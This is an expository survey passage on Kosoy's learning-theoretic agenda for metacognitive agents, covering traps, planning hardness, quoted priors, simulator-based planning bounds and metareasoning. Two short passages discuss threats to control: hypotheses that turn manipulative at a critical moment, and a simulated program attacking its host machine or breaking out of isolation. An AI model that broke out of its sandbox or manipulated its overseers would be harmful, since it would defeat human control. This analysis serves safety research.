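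This is a good objection to measuring regret one action at a time, with the payoffs held fixed. It does not apply to Kosoy's regret, which compares whole policies. The benchmark in this example would therefore be 0.75, which the agent gets by always taking the first option. An agent that always took the second option would have a regret of 0.5.

The larger difference is that boundedly rational inductive agents are myopic, meaning they aim only for the reward of the current decision. The agent in the guessing game learned P2 by spending 17 hours running P1, which earned it nothing at the time. A hypothesis that recommended those runs would be wrong if it predicted any immediate reward, so a myopic agent would have no reason to make them. The designer could treat the runs and all the later guesses as a single decision, but the agent would then need many such decisions to learn from.

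### The three theories side by side

| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality | Metacognitive agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is guaranteed | No efficient trader gains without bound at bounded risk | Average reward at least matches what reliable hypotheses promise | Low regret for true metalaws (proposed, not proved) |
| How fast | In the limit, with no computable deadline for every theorem | In the limit, with no stated rate | After enough observations and program runs for the hypotheses' complexity (proposed) |
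| Computational cost | Computable, with no stated running time | Slightly more than the time limit for hypotheses | Meant to be feasible, but no algorithm yet |
| Who chooses the computations | The deductive process, in a fixed order | Nobody, since all active hypotheses run in every round | The agent |

Logical inductors provably can have no computable deadlines for becoming confident of every theorem, however long its proof. This does not rule out a rate for metacognitive agents, because an agent can have low regret for a metalaw without knowing outputs that it could not have found out.

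## How would running programs help where mistakes cannot be undone?

No agent can guarantee low regret, with or without a computer, if it might fall into a trap (a mistake that permanently ruins its prospects) before it has learned anything. Traps also make it hard to compute a good plan, even for an agent with only a few simple hypotheses. Kosoy hopes that running programs can make good planning feasible despite traps, although it cannot replace knowledge that the agent could get only by trying something fatal.

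### Two mirror-image worlds

The agent with the two doors could not have low regret in both mirror-image worlds because the door locked behind it. Its regret in the worse of the two worlds is at least 0.5 for every discount factor γ, so more time would not have helped. If the agent could choose again every round, it could try the left door and switch if the reward was 0, losing at most the first round's reward. That round makes up a share 1 − γ of the total, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999, so the regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

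Other agents can create traps by remembering what an agent did. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that if nothing can erase their memory, the environment is irreversible. Kosoy also worries about simple hypotheses that predict well until some critical moment and then make manipulative predictions. At that moment the agent faces an irreversible decision, and its past observations don't help it choose.

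An agent with a prior still has a best choice. If it gives the left door a probability of 0.9 of being the good one, it should open that door, for an expected reward of 0.9. A policy with the highest possible expected reward under the prior is *Bayes-optimal*. Its Bayesian regret is

E[V(h)] − V(ζ)

where V(h) is the best reward available to somebody who knows that hypothesis h is true, E averages over the hypotheses, and V(ζ) is the best expected reward for somebody who knows only the prior ζ. For the doors this is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, whatever the value of γ.

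We can also describe the same beliefs as one hypothesis, "a biased coin decided which door is good". The agent behaves as before, but its Bayesian regret is now 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Kosoy concludes that even a prior with traps can have a learnable part. One can group the hypotheses that the agent cannot safely tell apart, treat the differences between them as chance, and require low regret on the rest.

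### Planning under the prior is hard

An agent might therefore aim for Bayes-optimality instead of low regret. Without traps, this is feasible in a weak sense if there are only a few hypotheses and each describes a small world. The agent can use posterior sampling, a standard method in which it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Each policy is easy to compute because it only has to work in one known world, and in the long run the agent does about as well as a Bayes-optimal one.

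Posterior sampling fails when there are traps. Suppose a bridge is a useful shortcut if it holds, but the agent is 99% sure that it will collapse, and nothing it sees from the bank changes this. The agent will draw the optimistic hypothesis 1% of the time and walk onto the bridge. The chance that it has done so is 63% after 100 draws and over 99% after 500. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy asked whether any other efficient method would work. She was told that the problem is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic. In general, an efficient algorithm cannot get closer to the optimum than a margin on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses.

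A one-way corridor of 50 rooms shows where the difficulty comes from. Each room has a red button and a blue button. Some buttons open a gate to a garden, where the agent earns 1 per round forever. Any other button moves the agent to the next room or, from the last room, into a pit where it earns nothing. The agent considers 200 equally likely worlds. In each world, exactly three buttons open the gate, all in different rooms, such as red in room 4, blue in room 17 and red in room 30. Each world has only 52 states and involves no chance.

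Until the gate opens, the agent learns only that the buttons it has pressed do not work. Its plan is therefore a list of 50 button presses, and its chance of reaching the garden is the share of worlds in which at least one of them works. There are about 10¹⁵ such lists. Finding one that works in every world is equivalent to solving 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, with rooms as variables and worlds as clauses. The best list's chance is either 1 or at most 199/200, so an algorithm accurate to within less than 1/200 would solve 3-SAT.

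Approximation is also hard. A random list works in 7/8 of the worlds on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always beat 7/8 by a fixed margin, even when some list works in every world. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) uses this theorem for a similar planning problem that lasts only three steps, but its result covers only policies that depend on the current state and the step number. The corridor needs no such restriction, because remembering more doesn't help the agent there.

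If the pit led back to the first room, the agent could easily solve the puzzle by pressing red in every room and, if that failed, blue in every room. One of the two passes would open the gate.

The number of hypotheses matters too. With ten worlds instead of 200, the agent would only need to keep track of its room and of which worlds were still possible. That makes at most 1,024 × 52, or about 53,000, situations, which a computer can work through easily. So the hardness result is about lists of hypotheses that grow with the problem, even if they stay short compared with the number of plans. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, found a similar pattern for worlds that involve chance. They asked whether an agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes in every world on a list. The question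 is decidable in polynomial time for any fixed number of worlds, but PSPACE-complete in general. (PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it probably contains much harder problems than NP does.)

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* left open whether Bayes-optimal planning is harder than NP, which would make good approximation results less likely. The answer depends on whether the worlds involve chance. If they don't, a plan leads to only one history in each world, which one can write down briefly and check. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) notes that a random draw from a list of deterministic environments is a single deterministic environment with a hidden state, and that planning in these over a finite horizon is in NP. If the worlds do involve chance, finding the optimal policy is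 PSPACE-hard, according to *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022).

### A prior written as a program

An agent that opens the wrong door cannot recover, but one that runs a program in which a simulated agent opens the wrong door loses only some computing time. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* relies on this difference and proposes to assume, as an approximation, that running most programs does no irreversible harm. If so, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial and error, even though it cannot learn about the world that way.

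Running programs helps the agent make decisions in the world if its prior about the world is itself a program, which Kosoy calls a quoted prior. Suppose that, with probability 0.9, the prior makes the left of the two doors the good one if a certain program P returns 0, and the right one if P returns 1. With probability 0.1, a fair coin decides which door is good.

The agent has not run P and gives each output probability 1/2. For the output assignments in Γ where P returns 0, the prior gives the left door a probability of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 of being good. For those where P returns 1, it gives 0.05. The average is 0.5, so the agent has no idea which door to open. If it runs P and gets a 0, it can open the left door and be right with probability 0.95. No further computation can raise that probability, because the remaining 5% depends on how a coin landed.

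The same construction works for a much richer prior, such as AIXI's prior over all programs. A program could sample from that prior if it had an oracle, a device that immediately reports whether any given program produces a given output. Nobody can build an oracle, but each point of Γ assigns an output to every program, so it can take the oracle's place. Running this program with a point of Γ as its oracle gives a probability distribution over worlds. Combining these distributions with the agent's beliefs about Γ gives the agent's overall beliefs about the world.

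With a quoted prior, the best plan is a mathematical fact that the agent has not yet worked out. In the corridor, for example, the 200 worlds already determine which list of buttons is best. Running programs cannot make 3-SAT easy, so the agent will not always find that list, but its prior may contain patterns that make a good plan easier to find.

### Learning what is safe in simulation

Kosoy has sketched a simplified model of how an agent might find such patterns. It starts with a prior ζ that lets the agent quickly compute the probabilities ζ(h) of the next observation after any history h of actions and observations. Any short list of small worlds meets this condition, because the agent can weight each world by how well it fits the history and average their predictions. Prediction is easy even in the corridor, where only planning is hard.

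Suppose a robot has to carry parcels across a frozen lake. Its prior contains 500 possible maps of where the ice is thin. If the robot steps on thin ice, it falls through and is lost. In every one of these worlds, the ice creaks whenever the robot stands next to a thin patch. This follows from the maps and the physics in the robot's model, but nobody has told the robot this as a rule.

The agent treats each ζ(h) as a program that it can run and form beliefs about. Its hypotheses about these programs, which Kosoy calls *metahypotheses*, are simpler than the prior. One kind is a small automaton that reads the history and assigns each of its states a credal set over the next observation. A more general kind is a family of such automata that share a rule for which actions are safe. The automata can otherwise differ, as long as safe actions never lead to a lasting loss in any of them.

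The rule for the robot needs only two states. When the ice under the robot is quiet, every step is safe, and when the ice creaks, the only safe step is back to where the robot came from. The automata in the family can differ in where the ice will creak and how long each route takes.

In the *metalearning* stage, the agent finds a metahypothesis that fits. It simulates a walk by choosing a step, drawing an observation from ζ(h), adding both to the history and repeating. After a simulated fall, the agent can go back to any earlier history and try something else, so the fall is not a trap. It can try every kind of step without weighing what it might learn against what it might lose. After thousands of simulated walks, it finds that every fall began on creaking ice.

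In the *metacontrol* stage, the agent acts on the real lake using what it has learned. It still doesn't know which map is correct, so it must explore, but it takes only safe steps. It may waste a few trips on slow routes. This stage is ordinary reinforcement learning without traps, where regret bounds are available.

The resulting policy is usually worse than the Bayes-optimal one. The best route might cross a creaking square, and a robot that reasoned carefully about all the maps might know which way to step from there. The two-state rule does not use this information. In Kosoy's terms, the agent has replaced an intractable planning problem with a tractable one that uses a coarser description of its prior.

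Kosoy argues that metalearning and metacontrol should run side by side, with the agent simulating from its current beliefs instead of its original prior. Suppose that after a week on the lake, every map the robot still considers possible puts the thin ice north of a certain channel. New simulations then show that a step south is safe even from creaking ice along the channel, so the robot can take a shorter route. Kosoy calls the guarantee she wants *opportunistic*, meaning that the agent should be able to exploit a useful metahypothesis if its beliefs ever allow one, and should learn whatever it easily can about the world.

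This approach may be related to the algorithms that learn automata from queries. A simulated robot that follows the proposed rule and still falls through the ice is a counterexample to the rule. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that planning could work this way if the agent can efficiently sample from its prior and turn every disappointing result into a counterexample.

All this is a sketch. Kosoy writes that there is "probably" an efficient metalearning algorithm if the metahypotheses are small enough automata that meet suitable conditions, but she neither states the conditions nor proves the claim. She also gives no bound on how much reward the agent loses by planning with the coarser description. A corridor with 200 arbitrary worlds may have no useful metahypothesis, in which case an opportunistic guarantee provides no assurance.

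### What simulation cannot supply

The robot can learn from its simulations only what its own prior implies. If the real lake has patches that break without creaking, and none of the 500 maps includes one, the robot could simulate a million walks without finding out. If half the maps have a silent patch on the left bank and the other half have it on the right, the simulations will show that the robot doesn't know which side is safe. As with the mirror-image doors, no amount of computing will show it which side to choose.

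Such knowledge has to come from elsewhere. One of Kosoy's other proposals gives the agent a baseline policy that is safe from the start. The agent explores only actions it knows are safe, and may discover in this way that more actions are safe, which it can then explore too. She has also proved a regret bound for an agent that acts only when it is confident that the action is safe, and otherwise lets an adviser act.

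Kosoy thinks people get their baseline from similar sources. Individuals learn from others what is dangerous, and humanity as a whole began with inborn instincts. Evolution had no adviser, but under our physics, random local actions seldom cause irreversible damage everywhere. An AI could get its baseline by imitating people. However, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concedes that with a rich prior, an agent can discover new safe actions only approximately, and guarantees for agents that sometimes take risks are probably out of reach.

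### The Simulator, the Learner and the Controller

The design with a Simulator, a Learner and a Controller applies the same idea more strictly, because the Learner finishes its experiments on the Simulator before the Controller acts in the world. This design belongs to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Kosoy and Appel in which an agent's hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside. The agent works out what it should expect to see by searching the universe a hypothesis describes for places where its own program is running. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy said that the theory started from the agent with its own computer.

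The agent has one fixed prior about the physical universe, and this prior depends on the outputs of programs much as a quoted prior does. The agent also has a class of hypotheses about programs, and the Learner tries to learn only these.

Kosoy's learning condition for the Learner applies to every hypothesis about programs in the class. If the hypothesis is true, the agent's expected loss may exceed that of the best alternative policy only by a margin that shrinks to zero as training gets longer. The margin can be larger if the hypothesis is more complex, or if it implies that the computations that would test it take a long time. The Learner doesn't have to learn anything about programs that run forever.

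Three details keep the condition from being unreasonable or empty:

- The comparison considers one length of training at a time. The alternative policy can change what the Learner does with that much training, but not what it would have done with less. Kosoy chose this so that the agent could not fall into traps during training itself.
- The agent's regret must be low even given that the agent exists. Otherwise it could do badly under a hypothesis that makes its existence unlikely, and the loss would hardly count.
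- The Learner can pick its experiments at random, so that programs cannot misbehave on exactly the inputs it tests. If many copies of the agent exist, some will get misleading samples, so the condition is lenient towards a policy that is close to a good one.

Kosoy has not shown that any algorithm meets the condition. She also leaves some assumptions about the Simulator informal, including that it can run any computation and that, with enough training time, every program that halts will finish quickly.

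### Can the agent trust its computer?

The condition assumes that the Simulator's reports are true. Suppose instead that it gives a wrong output in one run out of a thousand. If the errors are random, the Learner can repeat important runs and take the majority output. But if a hardware fault produces the same wrong output every time, repetition will not reveal it, and the robot might learn a false rule about the ice. Simple consistency rules like those Kosoy builds into Γ would catch some of these faults, but not all.

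Somebody could also run a copy of the Learner and feed it false reports. Kosoy answers that learning from a computer requires trusting it, so the condition should apply only to copies of the Learner that are connected to a real Simulator. She treats the Controller the same way, because otherwise the agent's actions and observations would lose their connection to the world. This is a sensible way to define the problem, but it leaves engineers to make sure that the machine works, and the theory offers no guarantee for an agent whose machine doesn't.

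### Side effects of computing

Kosoy's condition also does not account for the side effects of running the computations. Some affect the world outside the computation, since computers use electricity and give off heat, and a program might find a way to attack the machine that runs it. Harm can also occur inside a computation, which is sometimes called *mindcrime*. If the robot had to rescue people from the ice, it might learn the rule by simulating thousands of drownings, which would do harm if the simulated people were detailed enough to suffer.

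Kosoy ignores side effects because an agent that accounted for them usually could not experiment without limit, and the theory would then have traps in computation as well as in the world. She defends this choice with a principle from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls a decision problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. She argues that we likewise should not judge an agent by its internal thought process. She accepts that critics could say she departs from the principle that an agent should choose its whole policy from the standpoint of its prior, but she thinks the departure is justified.

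The fairness principle explains why an agent shouldn't lose points for thinking in an unusual way. It is a less convincing reason to ignore a simulated drowning, which would be as bad for the victim whether it happened in an agent's thoughts or in its actions.

Kosoy has a more practical defence against the danger that a program might break out. During training, nothing on the Simulator receives observations from outside, so a hostile program is unlikely to learn how to attack other systems. After training, any danger would come from the program that the Controller runs, and the learning condition takes that program's behaviour into account. She adds that designers could let the agent modify itself to be safer, though this would probably require a carefully chosen prior.

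The argument from isolation is weaker if the prior is rich, because a program can learn a lot about computers and people from the prior alone. The argument also doesn't apply to the simplified model, because an agent that keeps simulating from its current beliefs while connected to the world lets its programs benefit from everything it has observed.

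## What is proved about planning by querying a simulator?

The robot on the frozen lake used simulated walks to learn which steps were safe, but no theorem gives the number of walks it needs. Reinforcement learning theory has such theorems for a simpler case, in which the agent always sees the full state of its environment. Suppose the robot can see where it is and where all the thin ice is, and only the gusts of wind are random. Its problem is then a Markov decision process, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. In each query, the planner sends the simulator a state and an action, and the simulator returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

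As in the robot's simulated walks, no mistake is irreversible. The theorems also assume that the simulator matches the environment, so with a simulator built from a quoted prior, they would guarantee good planning only relative to that prior.

### A look-ahead tree of random samples

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, gave a method that works however many states there are. From the current state, the planner queries each action C times. It does the same from every state that comes back, and continues until the tree is H steps deep. Then it works backwards. It counts the states at the bottom as worth 0 and estimates the value of every other state s, with h steps left, as

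V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · (average of V̂ₕ₋₁ over the C sampled next states) ]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the robot can cross the ice or walk round it, with C = 3, H = 2 and γ = 0.9. Crossing earns nothing at first, and its three samples lead to states where the best next reward is 3, 0 and 3. The average is 2, so crossing is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Walking round earns 1 immediately, and its three samples lead to states where the best next reward is 0, 0 and 1. It is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1.3, which is less than 1.8, so the robot crosses.

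The planner made six queries from the starting state and six from each of the six states it reached, or 42 in total. A tree of depth 3 takes 258 queries, one of depth 10 takes about 73 million, and one of depth 20 takes about 4.4 quadrillion. With k actions, C queries per action and a tree of depth H, the number of queries grows as (kC)^H.

The number of states does not appear in this formula because the planner never needs to know how likely each next state is. It only needs their average value, and a random sample estimates an average equally well whether there are a thousand possible states or infinitely many. (A poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.) Sampling errors do build up from level to level, but discounting shrinks them. If each average is off by at most λ, the estimates at the top are off by at most

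λ/(1 − γ) + γ^H · V_max

where V_max is the highest possible total reward. The second term comes from ignoring everything after step H. It is the reason that the tree must be deep when the future matters. With γ = 0.9, a reward's weight falls below 1% after 44 steps, but with γ = 0.99 this takes 459 steps.

Kearns and colleagues describe ways to reduce the running time. The planner can take fewer samples at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to about its square root, and it can merge branches that reach the same state at the same depth. But they also prove that, in general, no planner can avoid exponential growth in running time. Their example is a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner must search a constant fraction of the 2^H leaves, which number about a million when H = 20.

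### Filling in a table

If there are few enough states, the planner can learn about all of them. It queries each of the S × A pairs of a state and an action n times, uses the observed frequencies as its model of the environment, and computes the best policy for that model. To get within ε of the best total reward with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of queries on the order of

SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

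Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved a bound of this form for estimating the values of actions. Their 2013 version also covered finding a policy, but only for small ε. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, for example, ε could be at most about 0.1, while the total reward can reach 10. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed this restriction and gave an explicit constant.

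For 1,000 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 52 million queries. With Zurek and Chen's constants, the guarantee requires about 86 billion, or 21 million per state-action pair. At the same accuracy, the guarantee for sparse sampling requires roughly 10⁹⁰⁰ queries for a single decision. Both proofs use loose constants, but these don't explain the difference between the two guarantees.

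The table also remains practical with a longer horizon. If γ rises to 0.99, the highest possible total reward rises from 10 to 100, but planning to within a tenth of the maximum still takes only about ten times as many queries. A large number of states, S, is a bigger problem. If the robot must also remember which of 50 parcels it has delivered, each position on the lake becomes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, separate states.

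The planner in these results chooses all its queries in advance. Choosing each query in light of earlier answers, which Kosoy hopes will let metacognitive agents do much better, can save at most a logarithmic factor on the hardest tables, though it can save more on easier ones. Zurek and Chen found gaps in the proof of Azar, Munos and Kappen's lower bound, and proved a matching bound only for planners that fix their queries in advance. The limit on adaptive planners follows from an earlier lower bound that does cover them and has the same form, with log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ).

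### When values follow a simple formula

A planner can avoid both a dependence on S and an exponential number of queries only if some regularity connects different states. The most studied kind is linearity. Suppose each state-action pair has d numerical features, such as the distance to the goal and the strength of the wind. The optimal action value q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Under the linearity assumption, q* is a weighted sum of the features, with weights the planner doesn't know.

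When the optimal action values are a linear function of d known features, only the d weights are unknown. If the simulator returned optimal values, d well-chosen queries would be enough to solve for the weights. But it returns only the reward and next state for a single step. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that, with such a simulator, any planner that is reliably close to optimal needs exponentially many queries on some problems, at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)), where H is the horizon and Ω hides constants.

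In the construction, the same action is best in every state, but it is hidden among exponentially many others. Trying the actions one by one would take too long. The planner could also infer the weights from the rewards of the other actions, but those actions give no reward until the last step, where informative rewards are extremely rare. If the advantage of the best action doubles with each step back from the end, a difference of one in a million at the last step becomes a difference of about 1 twenty steps earlier. The planner would need about a million queries at the last step to detect the difference there.

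Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) proved in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* that an exponential lower bound holds even with only about min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) actions, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. For 10,000 features and 100 steps, that is about ten actions.

Fewer queries suffice when the number of actions, A, is small and fixed. In *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021) assume that the optimal value of each state, rather than of each action, is linear in the features. Their algorithm, TensorPlan, needs a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is now the reward it may lose.

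TensorPlan starts with all possible weights and picks those that predict the highest reward from the starting state. It then tests them on simulated states. If the weights are right, every state has at least one action for which the state's predicted value equals the reward plus the predicted value of what follows. If the weights pass, the planner can earn about the reward they predict, which is at least as much as the true weights predict. If they fail, TensorPlan rules out every set of weights that would fail the same test and picks again.

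The number of failures can be bounded by multiplying errors together. With two actions, at least one of the two equations holds exactly when the product of their errors is zero. Each error is linear in the weights, so this product is linear in the products of pairs of weights. With d features, there are about d² such pairs. Without noise, each failed test adds an independent linear equation, so there can be at most about d² failures for two actions and d^A for A actions. With ten features, the limit is about 100 failures for two actions and ten billion for ten actions.

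### Planners that are also fast

*Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger assumption, that action values are linear for every policy, including bad ones. The planner can therefore measure any policy's values at a few states and work out the values everywhere else. The resulting algorithm needs few queries and little computation.

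The algorithm keeps a core set of state-action pairs whose features differ enough. It simulates the current policy from each pair, fits the weights to the total rewards, and switches to the policy that looks best under those weights. If a simulation reaches a pair whose features are unlike anything in the core set, the algorithm adds that pair and starts again. The core set can only grow to about d members (up to logarithmic factors), so the restarts eventually stop.

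The planner also doesn't need a list of all the states, because it queries only states it has already reached. It does this by saving the simulator's state and restoring it later. This matters for a robot arm, for example, because arbitrary positions for the arm and the objects around it would often put one solid object inside another.

The number of queries is on the order of d³/(ε²(1 − γ)⁸), apart from logarithmic factors. For ten features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 10¹¹. By the same rough count, a table needs fewer queries unless there are more than about 100 million pairs of a state and an action. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the assumed linear formula is. If the formula is off by up to η, the bound on the lost reward is proportional to η√d/(1 − γ)². With 100 features and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 makes this expression equal to 10, the highest possible reward, so the bound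 guarantees nothing. A second algorithm in the paper reduces the expression to 1 but needs more queries.

### Few queries but too much computation

Weisz and colleagues left open whether the kind of problem TensorPlan solves also has a fast algorithm. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) showed in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that it almost certainly doesn't. They considered problems with two actions and deterministic transitions, where the optimal values of both states and actions are linear. Earlier work had shown that a polynomial number of queries is enough for these problems. They proved that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can find a good policy unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in NP.

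The proof turns a logical formula into an environment. The formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and at most one way of setting the variables to true or false satisfies them all. Each state sets every variable to true or false. In each state, the environment picks a clause that the state violates, and the agent chooses one of the clause's three variables to flip. A small change reduces the three actions to two. At least one of the three flips brings the agent closer to the solution, because the solution satisfies the clause. The agent gets a large reward if it reaches the solution and almost nothing otherwise, so finding a good policy means solving the formula.

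Such a puzzle can take few queries. Suppose it has 50 variables and 200 clauses, and the planner knows how the environment works but not the clauses. The planner repeatedly picks a setting that satisfies every clause it has seen so far and queries the three actions in that state. Either the setting is the solution, or the three flips reveal a violated clause, which must be new. So the planner needs at most about 600 queries. But picking each setting is itself a 3-SAT problem with 2⁵⁰ candidates, and the simulator doesn't help solve it.

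Planning is hard here even though the agent sees the full state and every action has a deterministic outcome. In the corridor with 200 possible worlds, planning was hard because the agent did not know which world it was in. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) later strengthened this hardness result to an exponential lower bound on running time, under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT.

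The following table summarises the linear cases. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the number of features, the horizon and the accuracy, with no dependence on the number of states.

| What is linear in the features | Queries | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal action values, many actions | Exponential | At least exponential |
| Optimal state values, few actions | Polynomial | Not polynomial unless NP = RP |
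| Both kinds of optimal value, few actions | Polynomial | Not polynomial unless NP = RP |
| Action values of every policy | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Two recent papers study the case in the last row. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, ask whether efficient planning requires every policy to have linear values. Their planner only has to compete with a given set of policies, all of which have linear values. For one natural choice of set, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the set is NP-hard, even if the planner can query any state. Efficient planning therefore seems to need a regularity that also covers poor policies.

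*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the planner can sometimes do without the simulator. Earlier fast algorithms had to return to the same state whenever the policy changed, because old measurements described the old policy. The new algorithm stops changing the policy at states it has explored well, so its measurements there remain valid. If transitions are deterministic and every policy's values are linear in d features, its regret over T episodes of H steps is about √(d²H⁶T), up to logarithmic factors. With ten features and ten steps, the average regret per episode falls to 1 after about 100 million episodes. The theorem does not cover traps, because every episode starts afresh. For random transitions, nobody has found an algorithm that is fast and works without a simulator.

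### What the planner may ask

The kind of query can matter as much as the number of queries. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows this for prediction, where the learner's answers don't affect what happens next. In each round the learner sees a case and predicts its label, 0 or 1. A fixed rule from a known class determines the labels, but the cases can depend on each other in arbitrarily complicated ways.

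A learner without a simulator can fail even on a very simple class. Suppose the cases are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if the number is above an unknown cutoff. An adversary can always choose a number in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still be, so the learner never learns enough to predict the next label. A simulator that generates typical sequences of cases solves this problem by showing the learner which numbers are likely to come up.

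If the simulator only generates whole sequences from the start, the number of mistakes grows as d log T over T rounds, where d now measures how rich the class of rules is (its VC dimension). But the running time must be exponential in d for some classes. If the simulator can also continue the sequence the learner has seen, a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and its number of mistakes grows as √(dT). This algorithm relies on a subroutine that finds the best rule in the class for a given set of examples. For d = 5 and T = 10,000, d log T is about 66 and √(dT) is about 224.

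Voitovych and colleagues also construct one simulator that works for every process that some program can sample within a given polynomial time limit. A single algorithm using this simulator learns under all such processes, and its regret depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the process. This resembles AIXI's guarantee for prediction, in a computable form. But the learner needs more time than the process it predicts, so it still can't be smaller than its world. And if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient algorithm can make this universal simulator continue a given sequence, so the learner can't use the faster method.

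A metacognitive agent's envelope is more flexible than the simulators these planners query, because it can run any program. The core could solve the hard part of Kane and colleagues' puzzle with a single query that runs a 3-SAT solver, though that query might take exponential time. The number of queries is a sensible measure of work for a simulator, where each query is one simulated step, but an agent that can run any program could do all its work in one query. A useful regret bound for metalaws would therefore have to limit the programs' running time as well as their number, and also the time the core takes to choose them.

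## Which program should be run next, and when should the agent stop?

An agent that can run any program must decide which ones are worth the time they take. Researchers call reasoning about such choices *metareasoning*. Its basic quantity is the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if the agent runs a computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits this quantity to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991).

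Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 0.5, and option B, which is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Without computing, it takes A. If a program can reveal B's value, the agent can take B if it is worth 1 and A otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The program is worth running if doing so lowers the payoff by less than the 0.2 gained. Savage's bettor can use the same calculation to decide how much to pay for a digit of π. If A were worth 1, the program would have no value, because no output could change the agent's choice.

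### Looking one step ahead

To "continue optimally", the agent has to consider every sequence of computations that might follow. A common shortcut is to judge each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* describes a program that uses this shortcut to play the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions, but Russell and Wefald also showed that the shortcut is "untenable in general".

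The exclusive-or of two bits shows why. Suppose B is good exactly when programs P and Q return different bits, and the agent has these beliefs about their outputs:

| P returns | Q returns | Probability | B is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the agent runs P and gets a 1, the probability that B is good is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the same as before. Every other single output also leaves it at 0.4, so neither run has any value alone. Running both reveals what B is worth, and this information raises the agent's expected payoff by 0.2. If each run reduces the payoff by 0.05, the agent still gains 0.1 by running both. An agent that looks only one step ahead never starts, because it expects a single run to lose 0.05.

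The guessing game has the same problem on a larger scale, because the runs of P1 became useful only once there were enough of them to reveal P2.

### Beliefs as states, computations as actions

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, describe the whole problem as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the outputs seen so far, which determine the agent's beliefs. In each state the agent can run another computation at a cost c, or stop and take the option that now looks best. A policy's value is

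E[maxᵢ μᵢ − cN]

where N is the number of computations the agent runs and μᵢ is the expected utility of option i when it stops. (Choosing where to evaluate a function to estimate its integral is a similar problem.)

The exclusive-or example has nine states, because the agent may have seen a 0, a 1 or nothing from each of the two programs. The agent can find the best policy by working backwards. Once it knows one output, running the other program gains 0.2, or 0.15 after subtracting 0.05 for the run, so it should continue. The first run also takes 0.05, so it is worth 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1.

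Hay and colleagues prove that a rule that looks only one step ahead can stop too early but never too late. Whenever this rule runs a program, the optimal policy also runs one, though perhaps a different one. If the rule would stop in the current state and in every state the agent could still reach, then stopping is optimal.

They also prove that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example with A and B, perfect information is worth 0.2, so with c = 0.01 per run the agent should make at most 20 runs on average.

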